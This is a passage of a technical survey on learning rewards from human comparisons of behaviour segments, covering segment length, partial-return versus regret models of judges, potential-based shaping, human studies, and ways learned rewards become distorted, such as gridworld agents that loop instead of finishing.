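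The researchers summarised the trend with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if success always rises with length and averages 0 if the two are unrelated. For judges who scored by partial return, τ averaged 0.80 over the seven dataset sizes with noiseless labels and 0.51 with Boltzmann labels. Both trends were statistically significant, though the one with Boltzmann labels was visibly smaller. For judges who scored by regret, τ was 0.25 with noiseless labels, which was not significant, and 0.47 with Boltzmann labels, where the researchers considered the effect minor.

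For a given number of comparisons, a dataset of 20-step segments contains 20 times as many transitions as one of single steps. Knox and colleagues suspect a trade-off: longer segments cover more transitions but make it harder to work out which ones mattered. Their use of random actions may also have favoured long segments. Two agents acting at random have no steady difference in quality, so the difference between their returns probably grows slowly as segments lengthen, and the noisy labels stay informative.

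With noiseless labels, the partial return and regret preference models performed similarly at length 20, but the regret model did better at lengths up to 6. In a deterministic task, partial return and negated regret differ only by the V∗ terms for the segment's start and end states, which should matter less as segments grow. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because each model learned from its own labels.

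Christiano and colleagues made a cruder comparison in 2017. On their simulated robotics tasks, they replaced clips with single frames and kept the number of labels at 700. A program generated the labels by always picking the segment with the higher true reward. Performance was much worse with single frames, and they concluded that matching the results with clips would have taken significantly more comparisons.

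Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, found that the advantage shifted from shorter to longer segments during training. Their system learns a separate reward model for each of several simulated teachers with different preferences, such as fast running or saving energy. They tested segment lengths of 1, 35 and 50 on a simulated running robot, with 300 comparisons per teacher and five runs. Agents that learned from shorter segments improved faster at first but levelled off by about 200,000 training steps. Those that learned from 50-step segments then overtook them and kept improving.

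Here too, each teacher judged far more footage at length 50 (30,000 steps) than at length 1 (600 steps). Choosing the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were most uncertain helped only modestly. Adikari and colleagues conclude that the amount of behaviour a comparison covers matters much more than the choice of segments.

Longer segments do not always help. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares segment lengths of 25 and 200 on tasks with a simulated walking robot. The researchers expected the longer segments to work better, but performance was similar on most tasks. They suggest that walking is so repetitive that a short clip contains what a judge needs to see.

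### Intermediate lengths can win when footage is limited

If the budget is the number of steps a judge can watch, doubling the length halves the number of comparisons. Assmus and colleagues analyse this case for their algorithm SP3O, which trains a policy directly from preferences without fitting a reward function. Their judge scores a segment by its rewards plus an estimate of the value of its final state and action, and this estimate can be wrong by up to ν. The rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the judge watches N steps in total, the error in the estimated average score of a policy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

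(1/(1 − γ)) × √(n log(2/δ)/N) + γⁿ⁻¹ν

The first term of the bound grows with segment length because there are fewer segments to average over. The second shrinks because the judge's guess is discounted more heavily when segments are longer. For example, with γ = 0.9, ν = 2 and δ = 0.05, the bound is lowest at a length of 18 for 4,000 viewed steps, 23 for 10,000 and 36 for 100,000. A larger budget reduces the first term, so the learner can use longer segments to reduce the second.

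The best segment length also rose steadily with the budget when Assmus and colleagues trained HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They tried lengths from 5 to 40 in increments of 5, and six budgets from one sixteenth of their usual number of viewed steps to twice that number. They averaged the results over 4,000 runs for each combination.

The bound assumes that the segments' scores are known, but in the experiments the learner had to infer score differences from 50 simulated choices per pair. If two scores differ by 5, all 50 choices agree about 71% of the time, and the observed log-odds are then infinite. This is another reason to avoid very long segments when one policy is clearly better, and the bound does not account for it.

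The advantage of segments over complete trajectories also grew with the length of the task. Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods on three simulated robots, giving SP3O no more footage than the methods that compared every pair of trajectories. On the longest tasks, SP3O beat all three methods on every robot with at least one of the segment lengths tried. They also trained a language model to write less toxic text by comparing either single sentences or whole continuations. As continuations grew from 64 to 256 tokens, learning from sentences sped up while learning from whole continuations slowed down.

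Taranovic and colleagues also kept the amount of judged behaviour roughly constant, using 10,000 comparisons at length 64, 20,000 at length 32 and so on. They fitted a model of each action's advantage and used it to improve a policy in two ways. When they weighted each action by its own estimated advantage, success fell sharply as soon as segments had more than one step, and most of the drop occurred by a length of about 16. When they gave every action in a segment the same weight, based on the segment's total, performance was much more stable.

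These results depend on how the learner uses the answers as well as how much information the answers contain, because a comparison does not determine how to divide a segment's total among its steps. In another experiment, Taranovic and colleagues trained the advantage model once, on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, and changed only the segment length used to update the policy. Average success over ten robot manipulation tasks was 78.2% at length 64, 75.8% at 32, 69.9% at 16 and 64.3% at 8. The human or simulated judge compared only 64-step segments, and shorter segments did worse because the researchers used the model at lengths it had not been trained on.

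### A good policy does not show that the learner found the potential

The measure of success in all these experiments is how well the resulting policy performs. Shaping barely affects this measure, so a learner could learn nothing about the potential and still get a perfect score.

In two of the studies, there is no potential function to recover from the comparison labels. SP3O never fits a reward function. Taranovic and colleagues derive their labels from an expert policy's action probabilities, which stand in for advantages, and shaping does not change advantages.

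Adikari and colleagues come closest to a suitable measurement, since they also compare learned and true rewards state by state. In their main experiments, the rank correlation between the two was 0.71 on the running robot. Shaping can lower this correlation, but so can any other error in the learned reward, and they do not report how the correlation changes with segment length. A direct test would label the same pairs of segments under two shaping-equivalent rewards and count how many labels a learner needs at each length to distinguish the rewards.

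The best segment length for learning a policy can be a poor one for finding a potential, for example when rewards are sparse. Christiano and colleagues note that in some Atari games both clips in a pair often earned nothing, so their synthetic judge called a tie. They say that using clips instead of single states kept such ties from making up a large majority of the data. If one step in a hundred earns a reward, independently of the others, two single steps both earn nothing 98% of the time, but two 50-step segments do so only 37% of the time. Longer segments therefore help the learner learn where the rewards are. But under Boltzmann choice, p(1 − p) is highest when the plain rewards tie, so a boundary term of a given size is easiest to measure in tied pairs, which longer segments make rarer.

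## Which score people use when they compare segments

Nearly every result so far assumes that people score a segment by its partial return. Knox and colleagues describe two clips that make this doubtful. In the first, a car speeds toward a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car escapes an imminent crash and only scrapes the wall. The second clip has the lower partial return, because the car in the first hasn't crashed yet. Most people would probably still prefer the second clip. They notice where each car started and ended, and the boundary terms from shaping depend on those same two states.

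### What shaping does to each score

Suppose a judge computes the bootstrapped return by adding the optimal value of the last state, V∗(last), discounted by γⁿ. Shaping lowers V∗ by Φ in every state, so the added value changes by −γⁿΦ(last). This cancels the boundary term at the last state and leaves only −Φ(first). If two segments start in the same state, this term is the same for both, so shaping doesn't affect the choice between them at any length.

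With regret, the other boundary term disappears too. In a deterministic task, the advantages along a segment telescope, which gives

regret(σ) = V∗(first) − [G(σ) + γⁿV∗(last)]

Shaping lowers both V∗(first) and the bracket by Φ(first), so regret stays the same however long the segments are and wherever they start. This also holds when outcomes depend on chance, because regret is a sum of optimal advantages and shaping doesn't change those advantages.

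The table compares the three scores on two pairs of segments from the corridor, with γ = 1, β = 1 and Φ = V∗. Each percentage is the chance that a judge picks the first segment of the pair, with the plain reward listed before the shaped one.

| Score | What shaping adds | 0→1→2 against 2→1→0 | 1→2→3 against 1→0→1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | γⁿΦ(last) − Φ(first) | 50% → 98% | 50% → 88% |
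| Bootstrapped return | −Φ(first) | 88% → 98% | 88% → 88% |
| Regret | nothing | 98% → 98% | 88% → 88% |

The segments 0→1→2 and 2→1→0 have regrets of 0 and 4 and shaped partial returns of 0 and −4. Each shaped return is the negative of the regret because shaping with V∗ turns each reward into the action's optimal advantage. Someone who judges by regret under the plain reward therefore gives the same answers as someone who adds up the shaped rewards, so in a deterministic task, no number of comparisons can show which score a person uses.

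Segment length affects how much the three scores differ. If γ is below 1, the value of the last state is discounted more in longer segments, so the bootstrapped return approaches the partial return. Regret still includes the full value of the first state. In a deterministic task, all three scores predict the same choice between complete episodes from the same start state.

In these results, the value function changes along with the reward. If a judge's expectations stayed fixed while the reward changed, the bootstrapped return would keep both boundary terms.

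### Good decisions and good luck

*Change in expected return* is a close relative of regret. It is the partial return plus the optimal value of the last state, minus the optimal value of the first. In a deterministic task it equals negated regret. When outcomes depend on chance, it also counts luck, meaning the difference between what a transition brought and what the action was worth on average:

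luck = R(s, a, s') + γV∗(s') − Q∗(s, a)

Shaping does not change this difference either, so change in expected return is as insensitive to shaping as regret is.

The two scores still lead to different conclusions about gambles. In the earlier choice between a safe 0 and even odds of 11 or −10, the start is worth 0.5, so the change in expected return is 10.5 for a win, −0.5 for the safe result and −10.5 for a loss. If a win is worth only 9, the safe action becomes the better one, and the three scores become 9, 0 and −10. Their order is the same in both cases, so a noiseless judge who uses this score cannot reveal which action is better. The same is true of a judge who uses partial return, but not of one who uses regret.

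### Regret comparisons identify the optimal policies

Knox and colleagues prove that when a judge compares segments by regret, unlimited comparisons of all segments of any one length identify the set of optimal policies (Theorem 3.1). The judge only has to prefer the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and choose each segment equally often when their regrets are equal. Boltzmann judges and noiseless judges both meet this condition. The result holds even if transitions are random and the learner doesn't know the discount factor.

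In the proof, a reward function that fits the data perfectly must rank all segments by regret in the same order as the true reward. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal. Every state has an optimal action, so segments with zero regret always exist, and they tie for first place. The actions that appear in these segments are exactly the optimal ones. Two rewards that give the same ranking therefore have the same optimal actions and the same optimal policies.

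Under Boltzmann choice with known β, one can go further. Comparing a segment with a zero-regret segment reveals its exact regret. If the segment consists of one chosen action followed by optimal ones, its regret gives the advantage of that action. The comparisons thus determine every optimal advantage. In a deterministic task, the reward of each transition is

R(s, a, s') = A∗(s, a) + V∗(s) − γV∗(s')

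Two rewards with the same optimal advantages can differ only through V∗, so their difference is a potential-based shaping term. Regret comparisons therefore identify the reward up to shaping, at any segment length. The potential in the learned reward depends on the fitting procedure, such as its initialization.

However, the judge has to recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues compare this requirement to the common assumption in learning from demonstrations that people can show an agent optimal or nearly optimal behaviour. They expect judges with little expertise to be less able to meet it.

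### Separating goals from beliefs

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* objects that regret mixes what people want with what they believe about the environment. Suppose a judge wants the corridor agent to reach the goal quickly but wrongly believes that the corridor wraps around, so that a step left from cell 0 leads to cell 4. This judge thinks left is the best move in cells 0 and 1. A learner that knows the real corridor and assumes the judge does too will look for a reward that makes moving left optimal in those cells. An agent trained on that reward will walk from cell 1 to cell 0 and then keep bumping into the wall.

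The bootstrapped return can handle this mistake because the learner fits the judge's expectations as a value function V, separate from the reward function r. V need not be correct. In the example, V places cell 0 one move from the goal and cell 1 two moves away, while r still gives every move a reward of −1. The agent can then discard V and plan with r and the real map.

The paper supports this model with two axioms. They concern a judge's preferences between lotteries over infinite trajectories, which nobody could ask about directly.

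- **Reward representation:** some reward function r(s, a) accounts for the judge's preferences between lotteries. The judge compares expected discounted returns in the limit as γ approaches 1. A higher average reward per step wins, and if the averages are equal, the lottery with the higher total relative to that average wins.
- **Alignment:** the judge imagines that the agent will follow some policy in an environment with some transition probabilities. The judge prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that begins with that segment and continues in the imagined way.

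The long-run behaviour of the imagined future must also not depend on where it starts. This condition holds in the corridor because the agent always ends up at the goal. A task with two separate end states would violate it unless we treat them as one state.

By the alignment theorem, these axioms imply that there is a pair (r, V) such that the judge ranks segments by partial return under r plus V(last). They also imply that, for any pair that reproduces this ranking, r alone gives the judge's preferences between lotteries.

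The proof of the first result subtracts the long-run average reward from every step. Both imagined futures have the same average, so this leaves a finite total, made up of the adjusted rewards inside the segment plus a value for its last state. The second result relies on comparing long segments that end in the same state, which determines the reward up to scale and a constant offset. If one candidate reward places an action above the midpoint between the worst and best actions and another places it below, the first ranks a long run of that action above a long, even mixture of the worst and best actions, and the second ranks it below. The two rewards therefore cannot both fit the same judge.

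The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including ones that the environment could never produce. The proof may need such sequences, because it repeats the same action in the same state many times. Real clips contain only transitions that the environment can produce, so how much can be learned from them depends on the environment.

If each segment is a single transition, the learner cannot separate goals from beliefs, because a reward for arriving in a cell has the same effect on the score as an expectation of later reward from that cell. In the corridor, segments of two transitions are enough to separate them under Boltzmann choice, provided the segments can start anywhere and continue after the goal.

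Starting states matter for the same reason. If both segments in every pair start in the same state, the data cannot distinguish r and V from the shaped reward and V − Φ. Recovering r therefore requires some pairs with different starts. The paper also mentions that the model could include another free term for the first state, to cover judges who take the start into account. But this term could absorb −Φ(first), and then comparisons would provide no information about the potential, whatever the starts.

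*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* simulates two judges who both want a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One knows that the walls are solid, and the other believes that the grid wraps around. The learner saw segments of length 3 that began in random cells, and never saw a pair that ended in the same cell. It recovered the judges' shared reward from either judge's choices, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons. Multiplying one judge's value function by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning considerably. Comparing segments that ended in the same cell largely avoided this slowdown.

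### What people did in the delivery game

Knox and colleagues used their delivery game to test which score best predicts human answers. They described rewards to participants as gains and losses in dollars and let them play before judging. Of 143 participants, the team removed 58 who did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 made the 1,812 judgements. In the first round, the team deliberately included many pairs of segments that partial return and regret rank in opposite order.

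The team measured each model's cross-entropy on held-out answers. All the models used the true reward function, so the test did not depend on how well a learner could recover it.

| Preference model | Loss on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| Even split for every pair | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Fitted mixture | 0.548 |

The mixture gives separate weights to the value of the first state, the partial return and the value of the last state. Partial return achieves about half of the mixture's improvement over always predicting 50% for each segment, and regret achieves about 83% of it. Even the mixture's loss is fairly high, partly because people could answer that two segments were equally good, and no model can have a loss below 0.693 on such an answer.

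Partial return alone cannot explain people's preferences. Within groups of pairs that had the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the agent's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

The fitted weights show how people's judgements departed from each model:

| Score | Value of first state | Partial return | Value of last state |
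|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret (negated) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people | −0.53 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

People gave the last state almost as much weight as the rewards they saw. They gave the first state about half the weight that regret assigns to it, so their scoring was midway between regret and the bootstrapped return.

Suppose one agent in a corridor walks 0→1→2 and another walks 3→2→3. Both segments have a partial return of −2, but the first agent makes no mistakes, while the second wastes two moves and ends next to the goal. People who compare segments by regret would prefer the first with a probability of 88%, while people who compare them by bootstrapped return would prefer the second with a probability of 73%. With the fitted weights and β = 1, the probability of preferring the first is 66%.

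The weights also imply how strongly these people's choices would respond to shaping. Since shaping lowers V∗ by Φ, it changes the fitted score by

0.06 Φ(last) − 0.47 Φ(first)

If people judge in this way, about half of the effect of the starting potential remains and the effect of the final potential nearly disappears, whereas under partial return the two coefficients would be 1 and −1. For the segments 1→2→3 and 1→0→1, which share a start, shaping with V∗ raises the chance that people prefer the first segment from 87% to only 88%. Partial return predicts a rise from 50% to 88%. So comparing segments with a common start would reveal very little about a potential, even if the segments were short.

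These weights come from one game and one segment length. They may also understate how much people care about future rewards, because people's estimates of a state's value are unlikely to match V∗ exactly. The delivery game was designed to make bad behaviour easy to spot and the best behaviour hard to find. Its players had learned the rules and passed a test on them, so the data provide little evidence about judges who misunderstand the environment.

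### Changing how people judge

An engineer could also try to make people judge the way the algorithm assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests three ways of doing this: displaying each segment's partial return or regret next to it, training people to work out a score and judge by it, and changing only the wording of the question. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched those of a noiseless judge using the target score.

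| What the researchers changed | Target score | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the score | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed the score | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training in the same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training in the same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training in a different game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training in a different game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
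| Wording of the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Wording of the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Wording, in a game with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Wording, in a game with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Displaying the score had a large effect, although nobody told people to use it. But displaying it requires knowing the true reward, which would make learning the reward unnecessary. Pairs in which one segment ended early made up about 21% of the control group's data, 46% of the partial-return group's and 41% of the regret group's, so some of the difference in agreement may come from the mix of pairs.

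The training experiments provide a better-controlled comparison because every group judged the same 500 pairs. However, trained people also answered a different question. The partial-return group was asked which path had the highest "score so far", and the regret group was asked which had the highest "biggest possible final score". The measured effect therefore includes both the training and the wording of the question.

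Training people to use regret did not carry over to a new game with different rewards. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the regret group found it harder to focus than the partial-return group and felt less able to calculate its score. It nevertheless agreed with its score more often, with an average rating of 6.6 out of 7 against 4.8. Regret already matched almost 73% of the control group's answers, which also left less room for improvement. The learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour more often after training with either score, even though the regret group's answers had not moved toward regret.

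Changing only the wording of the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people toward partial return, but asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect. In the game with chance, where tunnels sent the agent to random places, the researchers asked which path people would prefer to start with, hoping to move them toward change in expected return. The shift toward that score was not significant, but the answers fitted regret significantly better than the control group's did.

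Each group in the training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests treat all answers as independent, but answers from the same person are probably related, so the tests may overstate how certain the effects are.

In the training and wording experiments, both segments in a pair started in the same state, so the value of that state cancels when the segments are compared. In the deterministic games, regret and the bootstrapped return with V∗ therefore predict identical choices. The score that the researchers taught as regret was actually the partial return plus the best possible reward still to come. The control groups' choices matched regret more closely than partial return, but this is equally good evidence for the bootstrapped return.

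The training that judges receive also affects whether their answers reveal shaping. When two segments start in the same state, answers that follow the partial-return instructions reveal the difference in potential between the segments' last states, while answers that follow the regret instructions reveal no differences in potential.

### What each model requires

Partial return is the easiest score to fit and to teach. The learner adds up its estimated rewards and needs no value function. But partial return leaves out the last state's value, and people in the delivery game gave that value nearly full weight.

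Fitting regret is harder because V∗ depends on the reward the learner is trying to find. Whenever the learner adjusts its estimate, it must find the best behaviour under the new reward before it can calculate regret. Knox and colleagues avoid repeating this work by preparing a set of policies in advance. For each policy and state, they calculate successor features, which are the total amounts of each reward feature, such as moves or coins, that the agent can expect to collect.

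For example, a policy that always moves right takes two moves from cell 2 of the corridor. Its value there is −2 if the reward for each move is −1, and −8 if it is −4, and the learner can calculate both without new planning. For each candidate reward, the learner estimates V∗ from the policies in the set that do best under that reward. In the delivery game, the set came from 70 randomly chosen reward functions, and the team removed every policy that was optimal under the true reward.

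This shortcut requires a reward that is a weighted sum of known features and a set of policies that includes reasonably good ones. It was still slower than fitting partial return, and the loss fluctuated so much that the team kept the best reward found during training instead of the last one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes an alternative, contrastive preference learning, which uses the regret model to learn a policy without fitting a reward function.

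The regret model's extra computation can reduce the number of human judgements needed. Knox and colleagues trained each model on labels it had generated itself on 100 random grids. With three comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour on 51 grids and the partial-return model on 41. With 3,000 comparisons, the counts were 96 and 91. They also divided the human data into sets, and the regret model again succeeded more often with sets of roughly 18 to 90 judgements. With larger sets, both models always led to near-optimal behaviour.

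They also tried the fitted mixture and the bootstrapped return with V∗ on the human data. The regret model matched or outperformed both at every dataset size, although the mixture had predicted people's answers more accurately. This comparison does not test the main advantage of the bootstrapped return, because using V∗ rules out mistaken beliefs.

The bootstrapped return takes much less computation than regret, because the learner can fit a separate value function V from the answers without planning. But the learner then has to estimate more numbers from those answers. With S states and K actions, a table of rewards has S × K entries, and V adds another S.

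## How the learned reward is distorted

If a judge compares segments by partial return and the learner assumes this, nothing distorts the learned reward. With enough Boltzmann comparisons of corridor segments, some of which continue past the goal, the learner finds a reward of −1 for every move. But people in the delivery game also weighed the values of the first and last states. A learner that assumes partial return has no separate term for those values, so it can fit these choices only by changing the rewards.

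### Advantages that pass for rewards

Suppose a judge compares segments by regret, and the learner looks for a function g whose sum over each segment explains the choices. Negated regret is already such a sum, because it adds up the optimal advantages along the segment. The learner therefore fits the data perfectly with g = A∗, give or take a constant offset. In a deterministic task this means

g(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γV∗(s') − V∗(s)

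This is the true reward shaped with the potential V∗.

In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues study what happens when an engineer mistakes this function for the reward and trains an agent on it. If the advantages are exact, the mistake does not change which actions are optimal. The proof uses the fact that the highest advantage in every state is 0. No policy can then have a return above 0, and a policy that always picks an action with an advantage of 0 has a return of exactly 0. All optimal values are therefore 0, and the optimal actions are those with an advantage of 0, which are also the optimal actions under the true reward.

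An agent that maximises the exact advantages behaves as the judge considers best with any discount factor γ, even γ = 0. In the earlier choice between taking 5 at once and waiting one step for 8, an agent with γ = 0.5 would take the 5 under the true reward, because 8 × 0.5 is only 4. But a judge who doesn't discount assigns an advantage of −3 to taking the 5 and 0 to waiting, so the same agent would wait under the learned scores.

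A judge who compares a driver's actions with those of an average driver, rather than with the best possible actions, still produces usable scores. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* proves that replacing the reward with the advantages of any fixed policy does not change the order of policies in the same environment. The replacement lowers every policy's value in a state by the same amount, which is the fixed policy's own value in that state.

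### Faster learning, or no learning at all

Shaping with V∗ can speed up training. In the corridor, an agent that starts with all Q-values at 0 already has the correct value for every state under the learned scores. Once it has tried each wrong move, it knows the best action everywhere. Under the plain reward, it must also learn how far each cell is from the goal, and that information spreads backward from the goal one cell at a time.

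Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 random grids. For each grid, they fitted the scores to 100,000 noiseless comparisons based on regret, then trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns Q-values by trial and error. The agent learned faster from the fitted scores than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantages.

An agent can use these scores without further learning by picking the action with the highest score in each state (greedy action selection). In the conference version of the paper, Knox and colleagues got better results from greedy selection with the fitted scores than from Q-learning with any of the three reward functions. Treating advantages as rewards therefore adds unnecessary training, even when it does no other harm.

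Greedy action selection is only safe if the person comparing segments considered later rewards. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* gives a counterexample with two states, good and bad. In the good state, staying gives a slightly negative reward and moving to the bad state gives a reward of 0. In the bad state, both actions give a reward of -1. Someone who compares single steps by partial return prefers leaving the good state to staying. An agent that treats this preference as an advantage will leave the good state, but one that treats it as a reward and plans ahead will stay.

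A reward learned from real data only approximates A∗, so the highest score in a state may differ from 0. Knox and colleagues compared greedy selection with full planning on 90 small grids, using 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, segments of length 1 or 2, and noiseless or Boltzmann labels. The two methods did equally well in 1,005 of the 1,080 runs.

To explain the other 75 runs, Knox and colleagues looked at loops, segments that end where they began. If some loop has a positive total score, an agent that plans with γ = 1 can repeat it forever and will never finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always finish. Which behavior is right depends on the task. In 73 of the 75 runs, the sign of the best loop's total predicted which method would do better. In the other two, both methods were near-optimal.

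Shaping terms cancel around a loop when γ = 1, so the exact advantages and the true reward give every loop the same total. Errors in the fitted scores do not cancel this way. If they are biased in one direction, they add up with every step and can change the sign of the loop's total.

### A constant offset can make wandering pay

The simplest error is a constant offset c on every move, which cancels out when the compared segments are equally long. Under the exact advantages, a round trip between two neighbouring cells of the corridor totals −2. The offset adds 2c, so the total becomes positive when c exceeds 1. Bumping into the wall scores −1 + c, which is also positive when c exceeds 1.

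With c = 0.5, the agent still walks straight to the goal. With c = 1.5, a straight walk from cell 0 scores 6, and every detour of one step back and one forward adds 1, so the agent does best by wandering forever. Greedy selection would still lead it to the goal, because moving right has the higher score in every cell. Discounting weakens the effect but does not remove it. With γ = 0.9, wandering becomes the better strategy when c exceeds about 1.17.

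An engineer can cause this unintentionally. Christiano and colleagues shift their learned rewards to average zero. Suppose an untrained corridor agent moves left 60% of the time and spends equal time in cells 0 to 3. Its average advantage is 0.6 × (−1.75) = −1.05, so shifting the average to zero adds 1.05 to every move, which is just enough to make wandering worthwhile. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing variable-length episodes from their tasks.

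Segments that continue past the end of an episode reduce the offset. On 30 random grids, Knox and colleagues found that including them moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, and more so with more data, but never all the way. Without such segments, agents that planned with the scores did poorly, while greedy selection was not noticeably affected. (One figure caption has the two methods the other way round, but the main text and the appendix agree with the reasoning about loops.)

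They also tried subtracting each state's highest score from all the scores in that state. On the 90 small grids, this removed every difference between planning and greedy selection. They still advise against it because it assumes people judged by regret. If people judged by partial return, the learned corridor reward would be −1 for both actions in every cell. The subtraction would make all of these 0, leaving the agent no reason to go anywhere.

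### Judges who don't discount and agents that do

Comparisons of short clips usually leave out discounting, but agents often train with γ below 1. A potential that the learner picks up from undiscounted clips adds Φ(s') − Φ(s) to each reward. For an agent that discounts, this is

[γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s')

The bracket is proper shaping and does no harm. The remaining term is a bonus for entering states with a high potential. Over an endless run, the agent receives

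(1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the potentials along the agent's path. A higher average therefore increases a policy's return under the learned reward.

For example, a cleaning robot earns 1 per step in a hall and 0.5 per step in a showroom. Changing rooms takes one step and earns nothing. Judges regard entering the showroom as progress worth 10 and leaving it as a setback of 10. With γ = 0.9, staying in the hall has a return of 10 under both the true and the learned reward. Moving to the showroom and staying there has a true return of 4.5, but the learned reward raises this to 14.5, so the robot moves.

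Proper shaping would add 9 for entering the showroom and then subtract 1 for every step there, for a discounted total of 0. The learned reward omits the subtraction. With γ = 0.99, however, the robot still stays in the hall, because staying returns 100 and going to the showroom returns 59.5. The average potential can never exceed the highest potential, while the true difference in return between the rooms keeps growing as γ approaches 1.

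In a task that ends, the potential is 0 after the end. A positive potential before the end therefore rewards the agent for delaying the finish. Suppose the corridor's potentials are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 0. Without discounting in the shaping, the last move to the goal scores −12, a step left from cell 3 scores −2, and the step back to cell 3 scores 0. An agent with γ = 0.9 that makes this detour before finishing gets −2 − 0.81 × 12 = −11.72, which is better than the −12 for finishing directly. The same holds at every return to cell 3, so the agent never finishes.

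The exact advantages avoid this problem because their best score in every state is 0, whatever the discount factor. Other potentials do distort the reward, such as those of judges who overrate a state or underweight the future. The distortion is small when the discount factor is very close to 1. Knox and colleagues planned with γ = 0.999 after fitting undiscounted scores, which leaves a bonus of one thousandth of the potential per step. In their 2022 paper, they explain that they chose simple tasks that did not require artificially lowering the discount factor.

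### People weigh the two ends unequally

With the weights fitted to human choices in the delivery game, the score of a one-step segment is

r + 0.94V∗(s') − 0.53V∗(s) = r + 0.53[V∗(s') − V∗(s)] + 0.41V∗(s')

The middle term is potential-based shaping with potential 0.53V∗. The last term adds a bonus of 0.41V∗(s') for each state the agent enters, and these bonuses do not cancel when the agent goes around a loop.

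The bonus does no harm in the corridor, where all values before the goal are negative, because it only gives the agent more reason to hurry. It can do great harm when values are positive. Suppose each move on a road costs 1 and reaching the destination earns 50, much as in the delivery game. The cell next to the destination then has a value of 50, and the cell before it has a value of 49. Under the learned reward, each round trip between these two cells earns −2 + 0.41 × 99 = 38.6. Driving on to the destination earns 23.5 once and then nothing, so an agent trained on this reward would keep moving back and forth between the two cells.

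With longer segments, the learner can no longer fit the bonus exactly and has to compromise. The judge adds 0.41V∗ once per segment, for the last state, but a reward function assigns a reward at every step. If each step's reward includes 0.41V∗(s'), the segment's total also counts all the intermediate states. If each step's reward includes the change in value instead, the changes add up to V∗(last) − V∗(first), and the unwanted V∗(first) term differs between segments that start in different places.

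A simple case shows what the compromise looks like. Suppose the values of the states along a segment are unrelated, and choices are noisy enough that fitting the reward is close to a least-squares fit. Let the learner add αV∗(s') + β[V∗(s') − V∗(s)] at every step to imitate a score of V∗(last). Over n steps, the first state then gets the weight −β, each intermediate state α and the last state α + β. The ideal weights are 0, 0 and 1, so the learner minimises

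β² + (n − 1)α² + (1 − α − β)²

The solution is α = 1/(2n − 1) and β = (n − 1)/(2n − 1). In the table, both are multiplied by 0.41 and applied to the round trip near the destination.

| Segment length | Bonus per state entered | Extra shaping | Round trip earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.410 V∗ | 0 | 38.6 |
| 2 | 0.137 V∗ | 0.137 V∗ | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.082 V∗ | 0.164 V∗ | 6.1 |
| 10 | 0.022 V∗ | 0.194 V∗ | 0.1 |
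| 50 | 0.004 V∗ | 0.203 V∗ | −1.6 |

With longer segments, more of the surplus weight becomes harmless shaping, and by length 50 the agent would drive to its destination. But the fit also gets worse. The learned reward leaves 40% of the variance in V∗(last) unexplained at length 3, and this unexplained share approaches half as segments grow.

The delivery game used three-step segments, yet the partial-return model led to near-optimal behaviour with the full dataset, probably because of the form of the reward function. The model had only a few weights, for things like road surface, coins and sheep, so it could not reward the agent for being in one particular cell near the destination, as a neural network that receives the agent's location could.

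Starting both segments of each pair in the same state removes the problem at any segment length. The first state's value is then the same for both segments, so rewarding changes in value reproduces the judge's preferences exactly. The learned reward becomes r + 0.94[V∗(s') − V∗(s)], which is the true reward with proper shaping.

When no reward function fits exactly, the learned reward depends on which pairs people see. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* shows that this can reverse the order of two actions. Suppose action *a* has a reward of 0 and action *b* a reward of 0.5. Each can lead to a state that the judge values at 1 or −1, and the judge adds this value to the action's reward. If *a* ends well and *b* ends badly, the scores are 1 and −0.5, and under Boltzmann choice with β = 1 the judge picks *a* over *b* 82% of the time. If *a* ends badly and *b* ends well, the judge picks *a*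 only 8% of the time. A model that scores only the state and the action will rank *a* above *b* whenever the pairs where *a* ends well make up more than about 57% of these comparisons.

### The old environment stays in the scores

Scores stored for each cell and action can mislead an agent once the environment changes, as the corridor with swapped actions showed. They can also keep the agent from using a new shortcut. Suppose a passage to the goal replaces the wall at cell 0. Under the plain reward, the agent should take the passage, for a return of −1 instead of −4. But the stored score for moving left from cell 0 is still −1, while walking the whole corridor scores 0, so the agent ignores the passage.

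A model that stores the plain reward and a potential for each cell would handle the change. It scores the new transition from cell 0 to cell 4 at −1 + 0 − (−4) = 3, so the passage beats the walk by 3, as it does under the plain reward. The potentials are now outdated estimates of the cells' values, but shaping works with any potential.

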